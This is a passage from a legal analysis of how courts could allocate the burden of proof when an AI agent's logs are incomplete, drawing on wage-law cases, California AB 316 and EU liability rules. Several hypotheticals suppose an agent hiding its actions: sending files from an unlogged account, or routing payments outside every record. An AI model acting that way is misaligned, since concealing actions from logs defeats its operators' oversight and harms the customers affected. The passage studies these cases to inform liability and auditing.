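The wage cases provide a reasonable minimum standard that an agent's account should have to meet. The Seventh Circuit allows workers to reconstruct their hours from memory, but it rejects accounts that contradict themselves or that other evidence flatly refutes. An agent's account that meets this standard would still need outside support, and it is most useful as a lead to that evidence. If the agent names a recipient who appears nowhere in the log, and the messaging company's records confirm a message to that person, the customer can rely on the records.

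### What the operator should have known

An operator may admit that its agent did the act but argue that the operator had no way of knowing about it. Employers often make this argument about unrecorded overtime. It can succeed because the Fair Labor Standards Act defines "employ" to include "to suffer or permit to work", and a company can't easily permit something it had no reason to know about.

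Sections 785.11 to 785.13 of *Part 785—Hours Worked* in the Code of Federal Regulations explain how the Department of Labor reads those words. Under section 785.11, an employee who stays after a shift to finish a task is working if the employer knows or has reason to believe they are doing so, even if nobody asked for the work. Section 785.12 extends this to work at home or elsewhere. Section 785.13 requires managers who don't want the work done to make sure it stops. Announcing a rule against it isn't enough, because management has the power to enforce the rule. These sections are published among statements of policy or interpretation, so they carry less weight than binding regulations.

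Courts say an employer has constructive knowledge of what reasonable diligence would have revealed to it. In *Brennan*, for example, head office sent memos urging employees to report all their hours, but their immediate supervisors insisted that the job fit into 40 to 42 hours. The men averaged 13 hours of overtime a week, and some falsified their activity reports. The company argued that it could not have known, but the Fifth Circuit held that it could not disclaim knowledge when part of its own management had "squelched truthful responses".

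Suppose the broker's written policy requires its agent to flag every blocked message, but the team that runs the agent treats flags as defects and keeps rewriting the agent's instructions until flags become rare. However good the written policy was, the broker would have no better claim to ignorance than General Motors Acceptance had.

The Seventh Circuit's *Allen v. City of Chicago* (2017) is more favourable to operators. Fifty-two current and former members of a police bureau sought pay for off-duty work on their BlackBerrys. They claimed overtime by submitting paper slips, and had been paid for three to four thousand hours a year that way, but many did not submit slips for the phone work. Supervisors knew about some of this work, but the trial judge found that the supervisors neither knew nor had reason to know that it went unpaid. The Seventh Circuit noted that nobody had told the officers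 not to claim it or disciplined anyone for doing so.

The trial judge found it impractical for supervisors to compare the slips with what they knew of each officer's evenings, because they approved many slips a day and some arrived long after the work was done. The test was what the employer should have known, which is narrower than what it could have known.

That reasoning is weaker for an agent, because a program can compare a mail gateway's deliveries with the agent's log every night. An operator that had both records but never compared them would struggle to argue that doing so was impractical. An operator that had only the agent's log could rely more on *Allen*, and the claimant would have to argue that a careful operator would have set up a second record.

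A Fifth Circuit decision from February 2026 goes further in the employer's favour. Jerry Merritt managed insurance agents for Texas Farm Bureau, which classed him as an independent contractor and did not record his hours. The trial court ruled that he was an employee and had worked at least 816 hours of overtime in two years. A jury then found that the company had neither actual nor constructive knowledge of the overtime, so he received nothing. The Fifth Circuit upheld the verdict, reasoning that treating the lack of a timekeeping system as constructive knowledge would wrongly shift Merritt's burden to the company.

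Merritt's lawyer, Kelly (2026), asked the Supreme Court to review the case in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, arguing that the ruling rewards the worst record-keepers: "the less you know, the less you owe". One of the defendants, Southern Farm Bureau Life Insurance Company (2026), replied that the decision does not conflict with any other appeals court's. The facts were unusually good for the company, since Merritt set his own hours, earned more than $550,000 a year and testified that he never told anybody about the overtime. But Kelly's argument raises a serious problem for agent disputes, because an operator can switch off logging in seconds, and a rule that accepted its ignorance as a defence would encourage it to do so.

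### Whether the operator may plead that its agent hid the act

The wage case most useful to an operator here is the Ninth Circuit's *Forrester v. Roth's I. G. A. Foodliner, Incorporated* (1981). The store that employed Billy Forrester paid him for the roughly eight hours of overtime he reported each week. He later sued for another ten hours a week that he had left off his time sheets, but admitted that the store would have paid for them if he had reported them. The court held that an employer does not "suffer or permit" work when the employee's own acts keep it from finding out about it.

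Forrester hid the work and then sued over it, whereas the broker's customer hid nothing and had no time sheet to fill in. The broker might argue that its agent hid work as Forrester did, by sending a file from an account that the log did not cover. But any concealment by the agent came from the broker's side of the dispute, like the supervisors' pressure in *Brennan*. The Ninth Circuit also warned that employers could not escape responsibility by keeping required records negligently or by deliberately turning their backs.

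The operator's knowledge can still matter, but this depends on the legal basis of the claim.

| Basis of the claim | Does the operator's knowledge matter? |
|---|---|
| The operator broke a contractual promise to keep files confidential | Usually not |
| The operator answers for its agent as an employer answers for staff | Usually not, if courts extend this rule to software |
| The operator was negligent | Yes. The claimant must show that a careful operator would have foreseen and guarded against this kind of harm |
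| The operator knowingly broke a rule | Yes, to the extent that the rule requires it |

The second row is unsettled. Employers are generally liable for what their employees do within the scope of their jobs, even if the employer knew nothing about the particular act. Baker McKenzie thinks general principles of agency law point towards holding companies accountable for AI agents too, and suggests looking at the permissions, credentials and instructions the company gave the agent.

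In a negligence case, evidence that the agent hid its actions is relevant but often won't be enough. The customer's case is weaker if the agent disguised a file transfer in a way no competent operator could have anticipated. But if the broker gave the agent a password to an unlogged account, the risk was visible before the agent acted. A careful operator would have logged the account or withheld the password, neither of which required detecting any particular message.

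### What California's AB 316 bars

California has ruled out one version of the argument that the agent is to blame. Under AB 316 (Civil Code section 1714.46), a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI cannot plead that it caused the harm autonomously. The statute took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

Legislators acted mostly as a precaution. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) reported no example of a defendant winning with this defence. It described one failed attempt in Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". A British Columbia tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

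The technology industry group Technet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. An amendment in September 2025 addressed this concern, so defendants may still raise other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and whether someone else was partly at fault. The broker could argue, for example, that nobody could have foreseen the agent's behaviour or that a vendor's faulty harness was to blame.

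The law does not make the customer's own case easier to prove. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) states that plaintiffs must still establish every element of their claims. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, told the committee that the bill left the plaintiff's burden of proof unchanged. In the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), the bill's author called it "a simple but powerful guardrail". It may be powerful once a claimant has proved what the agent did, but it has no effect if a broker simply answers that the customer can't show the broker's agent sent the file.

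A plea that the agent hid its actions is close to the boundary between barred and permitted defences. If the broker says that it owes nothing because the agent deceived it, the argument looks like the barred defence reworded. If it offers the same evidence to show that the harm was unforeseeable, the statute appears to allow it. Courts could separate the two by asking whether the argument would work for ordinary software. A company whose accounting program failed unforeseeably could offer its test results and the program's past record to show that it was careful. The broker should be able to do the same for its agent, but the agent's choice of its own actions should not strengthen the defence.

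## Estimating how much the log left out

A claimant who has proved that an agent did some unlogged harm still needs to estimate how much. Courts in wage cases accept an approximate figure but expect a method that the other side can examine. The usual method is representative evidence, which uses proof about a sample to draw conclusions about the whole group.

### The study in Tyson Foods

The leading case, *Tyson Foods, Inc. v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), concerned how long workers at a pork plant in Storm Lake, Iowa, took to put on required protective gear. According to Justice Kennedy's opinion, Tyson paid them for time at their workstations and, from 1998, added a flat four minutes a day for the gear, based on its own estimate. In 2007 it switched to between four and eight minutes for some workers and nothing for the others.

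Tyson never recorded how long anyone took. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents*, the Labor Department had told meatpacking companies in 2001 that they had to record the actual time and could not rely on estimates like these.

The workers' first expert, Kenneth Mericle, analysed 744 videotaped observations of people putting on and taking off their gear. His averages came to 21.25 minutes a day in the kill department and 18 in the other two, cut and retrim. A second expert, Liesl Fox, added those averages to each worker's own pay records. For one worker in the kill department with a six-day week, the sum would look like this:

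```
  39.125 hours at the workstation
+  2.125 hours for gear (21.25 minutes x 6 days)
-  1.000 hour that Tyson had already paid for gear
= 40.250 hours
```

Tyson would owe this worker a quarter of an hour of overtime. A colleague with 38 hours at the workstation would total 39.125 hours and be owed nothing. Fox found that 212 of the 3,344 people in the class fell short of 40 hours even with the added time, and calculated that Tyson owed the rest about $6.7 million. The jury awarded $2.9 million. It evidently thought at least one of Mericle's averages was too high, but it did not have to say which.

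### When a sample may stand for a group

Tyson argued that the averages hid differences between workers and asked the Supreme Court to bar representative evidence from class actions altogether. The Court refused by six votes to two. Kennedy wrote that a sample can prove the hours of everyone in a class if each member could have relied on it when suing alone. These workers could have, because they did similar work in the same plant under the same pay policy. He contrasted them with the 1.5 million employees in an earlier discrimination case against Wal-Mart, where local managers had made their own decisions about employees.

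How well a sample represents the group matters more than the proportion of the group it includes. The government's brief in *Tyson* describes a Seventh Circuit case, *Espenscheid v. DirectSat USA*, in which the plaintiffs offered 42 hand-picked employees to represent more than 2,000 who worked widely varying hours in different places. The court found this sample, about 2 percent of the group, unrepresentative. In this year's nursing-home case, the Third Circuit accepted a smaller proportion. The government called 34 employees on behalf of nearly 6,000, but they came from 14 of the 15 homes, did many different jobs, and gave consistent accounts.

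For an agent, the closest equivalent of a shared plant and pay policy is a shared configuration, meaning the same model, instructions, tools and logging settings. If the operator replaced the model on 15 October, runs from November are poor evidence of what the agent did in September. Even under one configuration, an agent may behave differently with refunds than with invoices, so the sample should include both in roughly the right proportions. An auditor can at least use a computer to pick the runs at random, which avoids suspicion that the claimant chose the worst ones.

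### The dissent, and who was owed anything

Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Alito, thought the Court had accepted an average in place of facts that differed from person to person. In Mericle's data, one worker in the cut and retrim departments took 0.583 minutes to put on gear at the lockers and another took more than ten. Mericle's average for that task in the kill department was 6.4 minutes, but one worker, Donald Brown, testified that he took about two. Thomas doubted that Brown could have used the study to win a case of his own.

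The Department of Justice answered part of this by arguing that most of the observations lay close to the average and that workers often rotated between jobs, which evened out the differences. It also pointed out that everyone wore some basic gear that Tyson's extra minutes had never covered, so anyone who had already worked 40 hours was owed something, however long they took to dress.

Thomas's objection is strongest for workers with just under 40 hours, because for them the average decided whether Tyson had broken the law. By Fox's figures, another 282 people would have had no claim if the averages were even slightly too high. Thomas argued that *Mt. Clemens* had relaxed the proof required to show how much an employer owed, but did not allow a sample to prove an uncertain element of liability. The Seventh Circuit made a similar distinction in *Osborn*.

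Chief Justice Roberts joined the majority but worried about how the award would be distributed. Hundreds of people in the class had lost nothing, and he could not see how anyone would identify them, since the jury had awarded only a lump sum. He wrote that federal courts have no power to order relief for a person who suffered no injury.

The trial court in *Bouaphakeo v. Tyson Foods, Inc* (2016) avoided the problem by accepting a method that counted only the weeks in which a worker had passed 40 hours even without counting Mericle's minutes, according to *$5.8M FLSA Jury Award Upheld*, a report from SHRM, the human resources association. In those weeks every unpaid minute was overtime, whichever average was right. The method also left out anyone owed less than $50, to reduce the risk of paying people whom Tyson had not underpaid. That left 2,722 workers to share the $2.9 million, which the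 court doubled. Judge Willett noted that the investigator in *Five Star* had similarly dropped four workers who were owed less than $20.

The same method would work for the purchasing agent with a $10,000 monthly limit. A cautious court would award estimated damages only for months in which the logged spending alone had reached the limit, and ask for better evidence about the other months.

The justices also disagreed about whether *Tyson* depends on wage law. Roberts read the decision as applying the ordinary standard of proof. If he is right, a claimant with a sound sample of an agent's runs can use it in any kind of case, without drawing an analogy to wages. Thomas thought the majority had created a special, relaxed rule for wage claims, which would not help a claimant outside that field. Kennedy's opinion supports both readings. He called a statistical sample a form of evidence like any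 other, to be judged by its reliability, but he relied on *Mt. Clemens* to explain why this one was acceptable. He also said that the answer in other cases would depend on the type of claim.

### Two lists of payments

In a case involving an agent, a claimant may have two partial lists of the same events, which the pork workers did not have. Suppose a company's agent pays household bills for 400 customers from their own bank accounts. Over three months, the agent's log lists 940 payments. The payment gateway, which passes the instructions to the banks and keeps its own log, lists 900. Neither list is complete, because the harness loses some entries when it restarts and the gateway loses some when it is busy. An auditor matches the two lists by reference number and finds 846 payments on both.

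The gateway's list can serve as a test of the log. Of the 900 payments on it, the log caught 846, or 94 percent. If the log caught the same share of all payments, its 940 entries are 94 percent of the total:

```
940 x 900 / 846 = 1,000 payments
```

| | On the gateway's list | Not on the gateway's list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the agent's log | 846 | 94 | 940 |
| Not in the agent's log | 54 | about 6 | about 60 |
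| Total | 900 | about 100 | about 1,000 |

The auditor has seen 994 different payments, so about six appear on neither list. Biologists have estimated fish populations in much the same way since the 1890s. They mark some fish, release them and check how many turn up in a second catch. Health researchers use the method to estimate how many patients a disease register has missed.

The total of 1,000 is fairly precise, but the estimate of six unseen payments is not. Even if all the assumptions hold, chance alone could put the true number anywhere from one or two to a dozen or so.

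The auditor then examines the 54 payments that only the gateway recorded and finds that 18 were wrongful because the agent had paid bills that customers had told it to stop paying. The average loss was $150, for a total of $2,700. If a third of the six unseen payments were also wrongful, those two payments would add $300.

### Whether the wage rule supports the last $300

The customers can prove the $2,700 in losses in the ordinary way, without the wage rule, because the gateway's records identify each of the 18 payments.

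The case for adding the $300 is that the company had a duty to log its agent's payments (assume its customer agreement promised this) and has been shown to have made wrongful payments that it didn't log. Only the number of those payments is uncertain. Under *Mt. Clemens*, courts should not refuse damages merely because the amount is approximate, and a regulator suing for all 400 customers could argue that the company should not benefit from its own bad records.

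But nobody knows which customers lost the $300. In *Tyson*, every worker had put on some gear, and Fox could add the estimated minutes to each named worker's known hours. Here, two wrongful payments would have affected at most two of the 400 customers. A customer who sued alone with only this estimate would have shown roughly a 1 in 200 chance of having lost anything, far short of the more-likely-than-not standard. The estimate therefore fails Kennedy's test. Dividing the money equally would give each customer 75 cents, and nearly all of it would go to people who had lost nothing, which is the result Roberts feared.

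Some individual customers could do better. Suppose a woman cancelled her gym membership in December, and the gateway recorded payments by the agent to the gym in January and March. Neither list has a payment for February. She has proved that the agent wrongly paid this bill twice, and it would be reasonable to infer that it did so in February as well. Her claim is close to those of the pottery workers, because she needs an inference only for the extent of a proven violation.

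The full $300 would also be easier to defend if all the payments had come from one client's money. The 18 known payments would establish the breach against that client, and the unseen ones would affect only the amount. But the wage rule is for people who have no convincing substitute for the missing records, and the client could probably find the unseen payments on its own bank statements. A court should ask why the client had not checked them.

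The $300 also depends on the one-third rate, which comes from only 54 payments. The unseen payments are missing from the gateway's list as well as the log, so their rate may differ. An auditor should check whether the 94 payments that the gateway missed were wrongful more often than the 846 on both lists. If they were, a third is probably too low. Given this and the uncertainty in the estimate of six unseen payments, the true loss could easily be nothing or several hundred dollars.

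Few payments are missing from both lists in this case because each list is nearly complete. With 500 payments on each list and 250 on both, the estimated total would still be 1,000, but 250 of them would be on neither list. Much of the award would then depend on the estimate, and any error in its assumptions would cost one side far more.

### When both lists miss the same payments

The calculation assumes that a payment missing from one list is no more likely than any other to be missing from the second. A fault that affects both lists breaks that assumption. Suppose the company's network failed for an afternoon, during which the agent made another 100 payments over a backup connection and neither system recorded them. The auditor would still find 940 payments on one list, 900 on the other and 846 on both, and would still calculate a total of 1,000. The real total would be 1,100, with 106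 payments missing from both lists instead of six.

The log will also look more complete than it is if both systems tend to skip small payments, because the payments they do record will overlap heavily. An auditor can reduce this problem by estimating small and large payments separately and adding the results. Plotting both systems' records by the hour may reveal an outage, since an agent that normally makes payments all day would appear to stop.

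Errors can favour the claimant too. If the auditor fails to match 20 payments because the two systems wrote their reference numbers differently, the overlap falls to 826 and the estimate rises to about 1,024. The auditor would also wrongly count those 20 payments as missing from the log. The operator should therefore ask to see the matching rules. The estimate will also be too high if the gateway is more likely to record payments that the harness has dropped, because the two lists will overlap less than they would by chance.

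Payments deliberately routed outside both systems are a worse problem than any of these. If the agent made 40 payments with a card that neither system covers, they could not appear on either list, and the auditor's three numbers would not change. The log would not show a suspiciously quiet afternoon either. The one-third rate would not help, because payments someone chose to hide are unlikely to resemble payments lost in a restart.

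The best check on all of this is a third source. The auditor could pick 40 of the 400 customers at random, ask for their bank statements, and look for payments that appear on neither list. If the estimate of six is right, a tenth of the customers should have about one such payment between them, or none. Finding ten would suggest a fault that affected both lists or a payment route that neither list covers. The statements would also show which of the sampled customers had lost money, which no calculation from the first two lists can show.

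### What a clean sample proves

Operators can also use samples, usually to argue that their logs miss very little. Suppose an agent sent 100,000 emails in a year. An auditor picks 300 of them at random from the mail gateway's records, looks for each one in the agent's log, and finds them all.

If the auditor checks 300 emails and finds every one in the log, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that no more than about 1 percent of the emails are missing. This is because, if 1 percent were missing, the chance of finding all 300 would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. One percent of 100,000 emails is 1,000, so the operator can't use this result to prove that the log is complete.

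When a sample contains no failures, dividing three by the number of checks gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate. To lower the limit from 1,000 missing emails to 100, the auditor would have to check about 3,000. That may be enough in a dispute about routine messages, where a few more or less make little difference, but it offers little reassurance if a single missing email could have leaked a merger plan.

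A claimant could misuse the same figure by saying that the audit found 1,000 missing emails, when it found none. The 1,000 is an upper limit and the true number may well be zero, so the figure cannot serve as an estimate of damages. The 95 percent level is also a statistical convention, and civil courts normally ask only what is more likely than not. For someone who began with no view about the missing share, 300 clean checks would make it more likely than not that fewer than about 230 emails are missing.

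The auditor must draw the sample from the gateway's records or another source outside the agent's log. A sample of 300 entries from the log itself couldn't reveal any missing emails, since every email in it was logged. The result covers only emails that passed through the gateway. If the agent also used a private messaging account, the auditor would learn nothing about the messages sent from it, even after 100,000 clean checks.

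### When no fair estimate is possible

The relaxed standard of proof still requires enough detail for a jury to approximate the amount, according to *Seventh Circuit Clarifies Standards for Proving Hours Worked in FLSA Overtime Claims*, the law firm Husch Blackwell's summary of *Osborn*. A claimant who has only the agent's log, with no second record, witness or way to rerun the agent, cannot meet even that standard. A second list doesn't help much if it hardly overlaps with the first, because with only two payments in common, one more or one fewer match would greatly change the estimated total.

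An average can also be meaningless when losses vary too much. Thomas thought an average was unfair for the cut and retrim departments, where the slowest worker took about 17 times as long as the fastest to put on gear at the lockers. An agent's payments can vary far more, from $5 to $500,000. If one huge payment accounts for most of the known losses, nobody can sensibly estimate the loss from an unseen payment. The claimant could estimate only the small payments, which would give a low figure that the operator would find hard to attack.

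Sampling also cannot settle a dispute about a single event. The mortgage broker's customer wants to know whether the agent sent a particular file during a specific seven-minute period. Even a perfect estimate that the log misses 6 percent of the agent's messages would not show that the agent sent the file.

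## How far the burden moves and how the operator can answer

Suppose the mortgage broker's customers have proved that its AI agent sent files to an outside address and have made a fair estimate of how many. The broker must now respond, and the rule the court applies determines how strong that response must be. Under the mildest rules, the broker can win by casting enough doubt on the estimate. Under the strictest, it loses unless it persuades the judge that it did nothing wrong.

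### Lost records and records nobody made

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits what American federal courts can do when a party loses electronic records. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida said in a 2025 order that a court can act under the rule only if the party lost information it should have kept for a lawsuit, the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and further disclosure cannot restore or replace it.

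If the loss has harmed the opponent's case, the judge can order measures to repair the harm, such as letting the opponent tell the jury what happened to the records. Harsher measures include presuming that the lost records were unfavourable or entering judgment without a trial. Allman (2024) explains that since December 2015 federal courts can impose these harsher measures only on a party with "specific intent" to deprive its opponent of the information. Before then, some courts allowed an adverse inference for negligence alone.

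Suppose the customer threatens to sue in November, the broker forgets to suspend its automatic deletions, and its network records for the seven unlogged minutes are deleted in December. The judge could let the jury hear about this carelessness but could not tell jurors to presume that the lost records showed the file leaving. The judge could give that instruction if a manager had deleted the records to win the case.

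The rule applies only to information that was lost, so it doesn't cover entries the harness never wrote. It also doesn't cover entries deleted before anyone had reason to expect a lawsuit, even if another law required the company to keep them. According to the rulemakers' official note, a separate recordkeeping duty isn't necessarily a duty to keep the records for a particular lawsuit.

This gives operators an odd incentive not to keep logs. An operator that logs everything and then destroys the log during a lawsuit can lose the whole case, while one that never turned logging on faces no sanctions under Rule 37(e).

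The wage rule from *Mt. Clemens* does cover missing entries, because it depends on a duty to make records and does not require bad intent. But it gives the claimant less than Rule 37(e) does. A presumption under Rule 37(e) could establish that the agent sent the file, whereas *Mt. Clemens* only helps establish how much harm an already proven violation caused. That difference is reasonable because a party that destroys evidence on purpose probably has something to hide, while an operator with an incomplete log may simply have bought a cheap harness.

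### What the wage rule shifts

In *Mt. Clemens*, the Supreme Court wrote that once a worker makes a fair estimate, the employer must "come forward with evidence" showing either the exact hours or that the estimate is unreasonable. It is not obvious whether this shifts only the burden of production or also the burden of persuasion.

The answer matters when both sides offer plausible figures. Suppose the mail gateway's surviving records show that the broker's agent sent four files a day on five days in October. The customers assume the same rate for the month's other 17 working days, which gives 68 more files. The broker produces bills from its AI provider suggesting that the agent ran on only 10 of those 17 days, which gives 40. The bills are hard to interpret, and the judge finds the two figures equally believable.

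If only the burden of production has moved, the customers still have to persuade the judge, so they win on the 40 files they have proved and lose on the other 28. If the burden of persuasion has moved too, the broker pays for all 68.

The Court's wording fits the milder reading better. A party meets a burden of production by coming forward with evidence, and under Rule 301 most federal presumptions shift only that burden. The Court also wrote that the judge "may" award damages if the employer offers nothing. A judge who finds the worker's estimate unconvincing can therefore reject it even when the employer has not answered.

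In practice, the milder version is often enough, because a party without records seldom has good evidence to offer, as Five Star found with its president's chart. But a poor log does not guarantee that the claimant will win every close question.

### Stronger wage rules

California's rule on meal breaks goes further by presuming the violation itself. In *Donohue v. AMN Services, LLC* (2021), a nurse recruiter sued a staffing company whose timekeeping software rounded every time punch to the nearest ten minutes. If an employee left for lunch at 11:02 and returned at 11:25, the software recorded a break from 11:00 to 11:30. California requires a 30-minute break, so the recorded break appeared to comply even though the actual one was seven minutes too short.

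The California Supreme Court held that employers cannot round time punches for meal breaks. It also held that if time records show a missing, short or late break, a court must presume a violation. The employer can rebut this presumption by proving that it offered a proper break and the worker chose to work, or that it paid the worker the extra amount due.

The presumption works well because an employer must provide and record a break on every long shift. If the record is missing, it is reasonable to suspect the break never happened. The same reasoning applies to agents whenever a rule requires a specific step, such as a manager's approval before an email leaves the company. If a court applied a rule like California's to the firm that lost an hour of its approval records, it would presume that nobody had approved the disputed email, and the firm would have to prove that a manager had.

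This doesn't carry over to a leak, because a missing record of a leak would ordinarily suggest that no leak happened, whereas a missing approval record suggests that no approval happened. To help the broker's customer, the presumption would have to treat a missing entry as a sign that the agent did something. A legislature might still want such a rule to encourage logging, but it could not justify the rule by what usually happens.

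New York shifts the burden of persuasion to employers that fail to keep adequate records. Under section 196-a of its Labor Law, such an employer must prove that it paid the complaining employee. In *Gamero v. Koodo Sushi Corp.* (2017), a federal court in New York explained that the employer has to show that it paid the wages it owed, and cannot meet this burden just by attacking the worker's estimate. A broker under a similar rule would lose on the disputed 28 files if its evidence left the customers' figure as likely to be right as wrong.

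In Britain, the employer bears the burden of proof even if its records have no gaps. Under section 28 of the National Minimum Wage Act 1998, a worker who claims unpaid minimum wage is presumed to qualify for it and to have received less than the minimum, unless the employer proves otherwise. Excellent records make this burden far easier to meet.

These stronger rules are fair partly because the employer has to prove something it did, and a payslip or bank transfer can prove that it paid. The broker would have to prove that its agent did not send a file by any route, which no single document could establish. A New York or British rule would suit a dispute over whether an agent obtained consent or carried out a required check. But for leaks and other forbidden acts, it would make operators pay for many harms in which their agents played no part.

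### Why a German court refused to shift the burden

Germany's Federal Labour Court reached a very different result in May 2022, in case 5 AZR 359/21. A delivery driver for a retail business had recorded the start and end of each working day electronically, but the system did not record breaks. When he left the job, he claimed €5,222.67 for 348 hours of overtime. He said he had worked through his breaks because he could not have finished his deliveries otherwise.

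The driver relied on a 2019 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, which held that employers must have an objective, reliable and accessible system for measuring daily working time. A local labour court in Emden agreed with him that the employer's breach of this duty made his case easier to prove. The Federal Labour Court disagreed, reasoning that the EU duty came from rules that protect workers' health and safety, and that those rules generally do not govern pay. A breach therefore did not change who had to prove overtime in a claim for wages. The driver still had to explain why his deliveries required him to skip breaks, and it was not enough to say generally that he had worked through them.

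The provider of an AI agent could make the same argument about Article 12 of the EU AI Act, whose stated purposes for logging do not include helping injured people win compensation. A German court might well conclude that a breach should lead to a fine but not affect a private claim.

American wage law avoids this problem because the same statute creates both the recordkeeping duty and the right to unpaid wages, and the two serve the same purpose. If lawmakers want a logging duty to affect the burden of proof, they should write that into the law. The European Union has partly done so for defective products.

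### The 2019 proposal on missing logs

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, a group of legal experts advising the European Commission, recommended requiring producers to build logging into a technology if the logged information is typically essential for establishing whether one of its risks materialised (*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*, 2019). The duty would depend on the cost of logging, the size of the risk, whether there are other ways to get the information, and any harm to other people's rights.

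The experts thought self-driving cars should keep logs because accidents are frequent and serious, the cars are expensive anyway, and investigators could hardly reconstruct events without the data. They thought a talking doll with AI should not, because a log of its conversations would record children, and the damage to privacy would outweigh any benefit.

Under the proposal, if the information is missing or the defendant refuses to hand it over, a court would presume that it would have proved the claimant's point. In the report's example, two self-driving cars exchange signals to decide which enters a lane first. They crash, and the owner of one car refuses to disclose its data. The court would presume that her car signaled the other to go first and then went first itself.

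The result would be the same if her car had never logged the signals. If she could not rebut the presumption, she would have to compensate the injured person, but she could then recover the money from the producer that had failed to provide logging. This part of the proposal is attractive because the injured person does not have to work out which company caused the gap.

Unlike Rule 37(e), the proposal treats a log that someone destroyed the same as one that never existed. It also goes beyond *Mt. Clemens*, because the presumption can cover any condition of liability, including causation. If the broker's agent was required to log messages from every account it could use, the customer could ask the court to presume that the missing record would have shown the agent sending the file.

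It is harder to say whether the court should agree. In the example of the two cars, nobody disputes that they collided, and the missing signal affects only the question of which car was at fault. The broker's customer, however, does not know whether the agent was involved at all. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies also kept the general principle that victims must prove what caused their harm, although it allowed its rule on missing logs to override that principle. A sensible compromise would be to apply the presumption only after the customer produces some evidence pointing to the agent, such as proof that it opened the file that day and had the account password.

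### From the withdrawn proposal to the Product Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which a draft text from the Council of the EU described as common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for fault-based claims. If a company disobeyed a court order to disclose or preserve evidence about a high-risk AI system, the court would presume the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove.

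Another presumption could link the company's fault to what the AI system did. But the claimant would still have had to prove that the system's output, or its failure to produce one, caused the damage. The broker's customer cannot prove that from a log with no entry, so the proposal would have helped much less than the one from 2019. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

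The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually known as the Product Liability Directive, remains in place. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. It applies to products that first go on the market or into service in the EU after 8 December 2026, a date that a correction in May made one day earlier. Older products remain under the 1985 directive that it replaces.

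An agent first sold in 2025 may still come under the new rules later. According to the new directive's preamble, in the text from the Council of the EU, a product should count as new from the moment a software update or continuous learning substantially modifies it. A provider that gives an old agent the power to make payments could have trouble arguing that the agent still counts as a 2025 product.

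EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Claimants should check that their country has done so, because a directive binds governments, and one private party ordinarily can't enforce it directly against another. Courts in a country that misses the deadline must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

The directive's presumptions will help only some claimants, because only individuals can recover damages, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. The mortgage customer lost a cheap loan because somebody leaked a file. The leak did not destroy or corrupt the file, so the customer would have to rely on contract or negligence instead.

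The directive applies mainly to manufacturers, importers and other product suppliers, so a company that merely uses an agent is usually not liable under it. But a company counts as a manufacturer if it develops an agent for its own use, or if it substantially modifies somebody else's agent outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it into service.

### Whether a missing log counts as a defect

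Article 10 keeps the burden of proof on the claimant, who must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. It then lists situations in which a court must presume some of these unless the defendant proves otherwise.

| Situation | Does a missing log entry trigger the presumption? |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence it has, after the claimant has shown a plausible claim | No, if the entry never existed and the defendant hands over everything else |
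| The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | Yes, if the law required the product to be able to log the event |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use | No, the claimant needs other evidence of the malfunction |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Not by itself, though it may help to show the difficulty |

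A company can't always avoid the presumption about disclosure by handing over raw data. According to the preamble, a court can order the defendant to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it already has. The provider of an agent might have to match entries from four systems into a single timeline, but it would not have to create entries that are missing from all four.

The presumption about safety requirements is the one that covers missing logging. According to the Council of the EU's text of the preamble, it applies to products that lack "the means to log information about the operation of the product" where EU or national law requires them. This is the clearest link between a logging duty and the burden of proof in these laws. At least for product claims, it also removes the objection that defeated the German driver, because the legislators have explicitly tied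 logging to liability.

The AI Act's logging duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so for at least a year the presumption can rest on logging only where another law requires it. For example, EU law already requires event data recorders in new car models.

Suppose that in 2029 a company starts selling an insulin pump whose AI software chooses each dose. The law then requires the pump to be able to log its doses, but the software can't record the ones it gives at night. A patient collapses at three in the morning. She can prove that the pump lacked a required logging function, so the court must presume it was defective.

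She still has to connect the defect to her collapse. The court must presume this connection if the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect in question". But the defect she has proved is a missing log, which doesn't cause an overdose, and the manufacturer will argue that a pump can dose correctly all night without keeping a log.

Her best remaining argument is the presumption for cases of excessive difficulty. Under the preamble, she has to explain why proof is so difficult but does not have to prove the difficulty or explain how the AI works. She must then show that a defect likely caused an overdose. If a separate glucose monitor recorded a steep fall in her blood sugar, and she had neither exercised nor injected extra insulin, she would have a good case. Without the monitor or similar evidence, the missing log would probably not be enough.

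The presumption of difficulty helps claimants more in some countries than in others. According to the preamble, national law often requires a high degree of probability, and "likely" is meant to be an easier standard. The presumption could change the result in a country where judges normally want to be almost certain, but it would matter less in Ireland, where claimants already win if their account is more likely than not.

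The directive does not allow EU countries to make product liability stricter or more lenient on the matters it covers. France, for example, could not add the 2019 proposal's wider presumption to product liability claims. It could still consider such a presumption for negligence or breach of contract claims, which the directive leaves to national law.

### When courts presume that the computer is right

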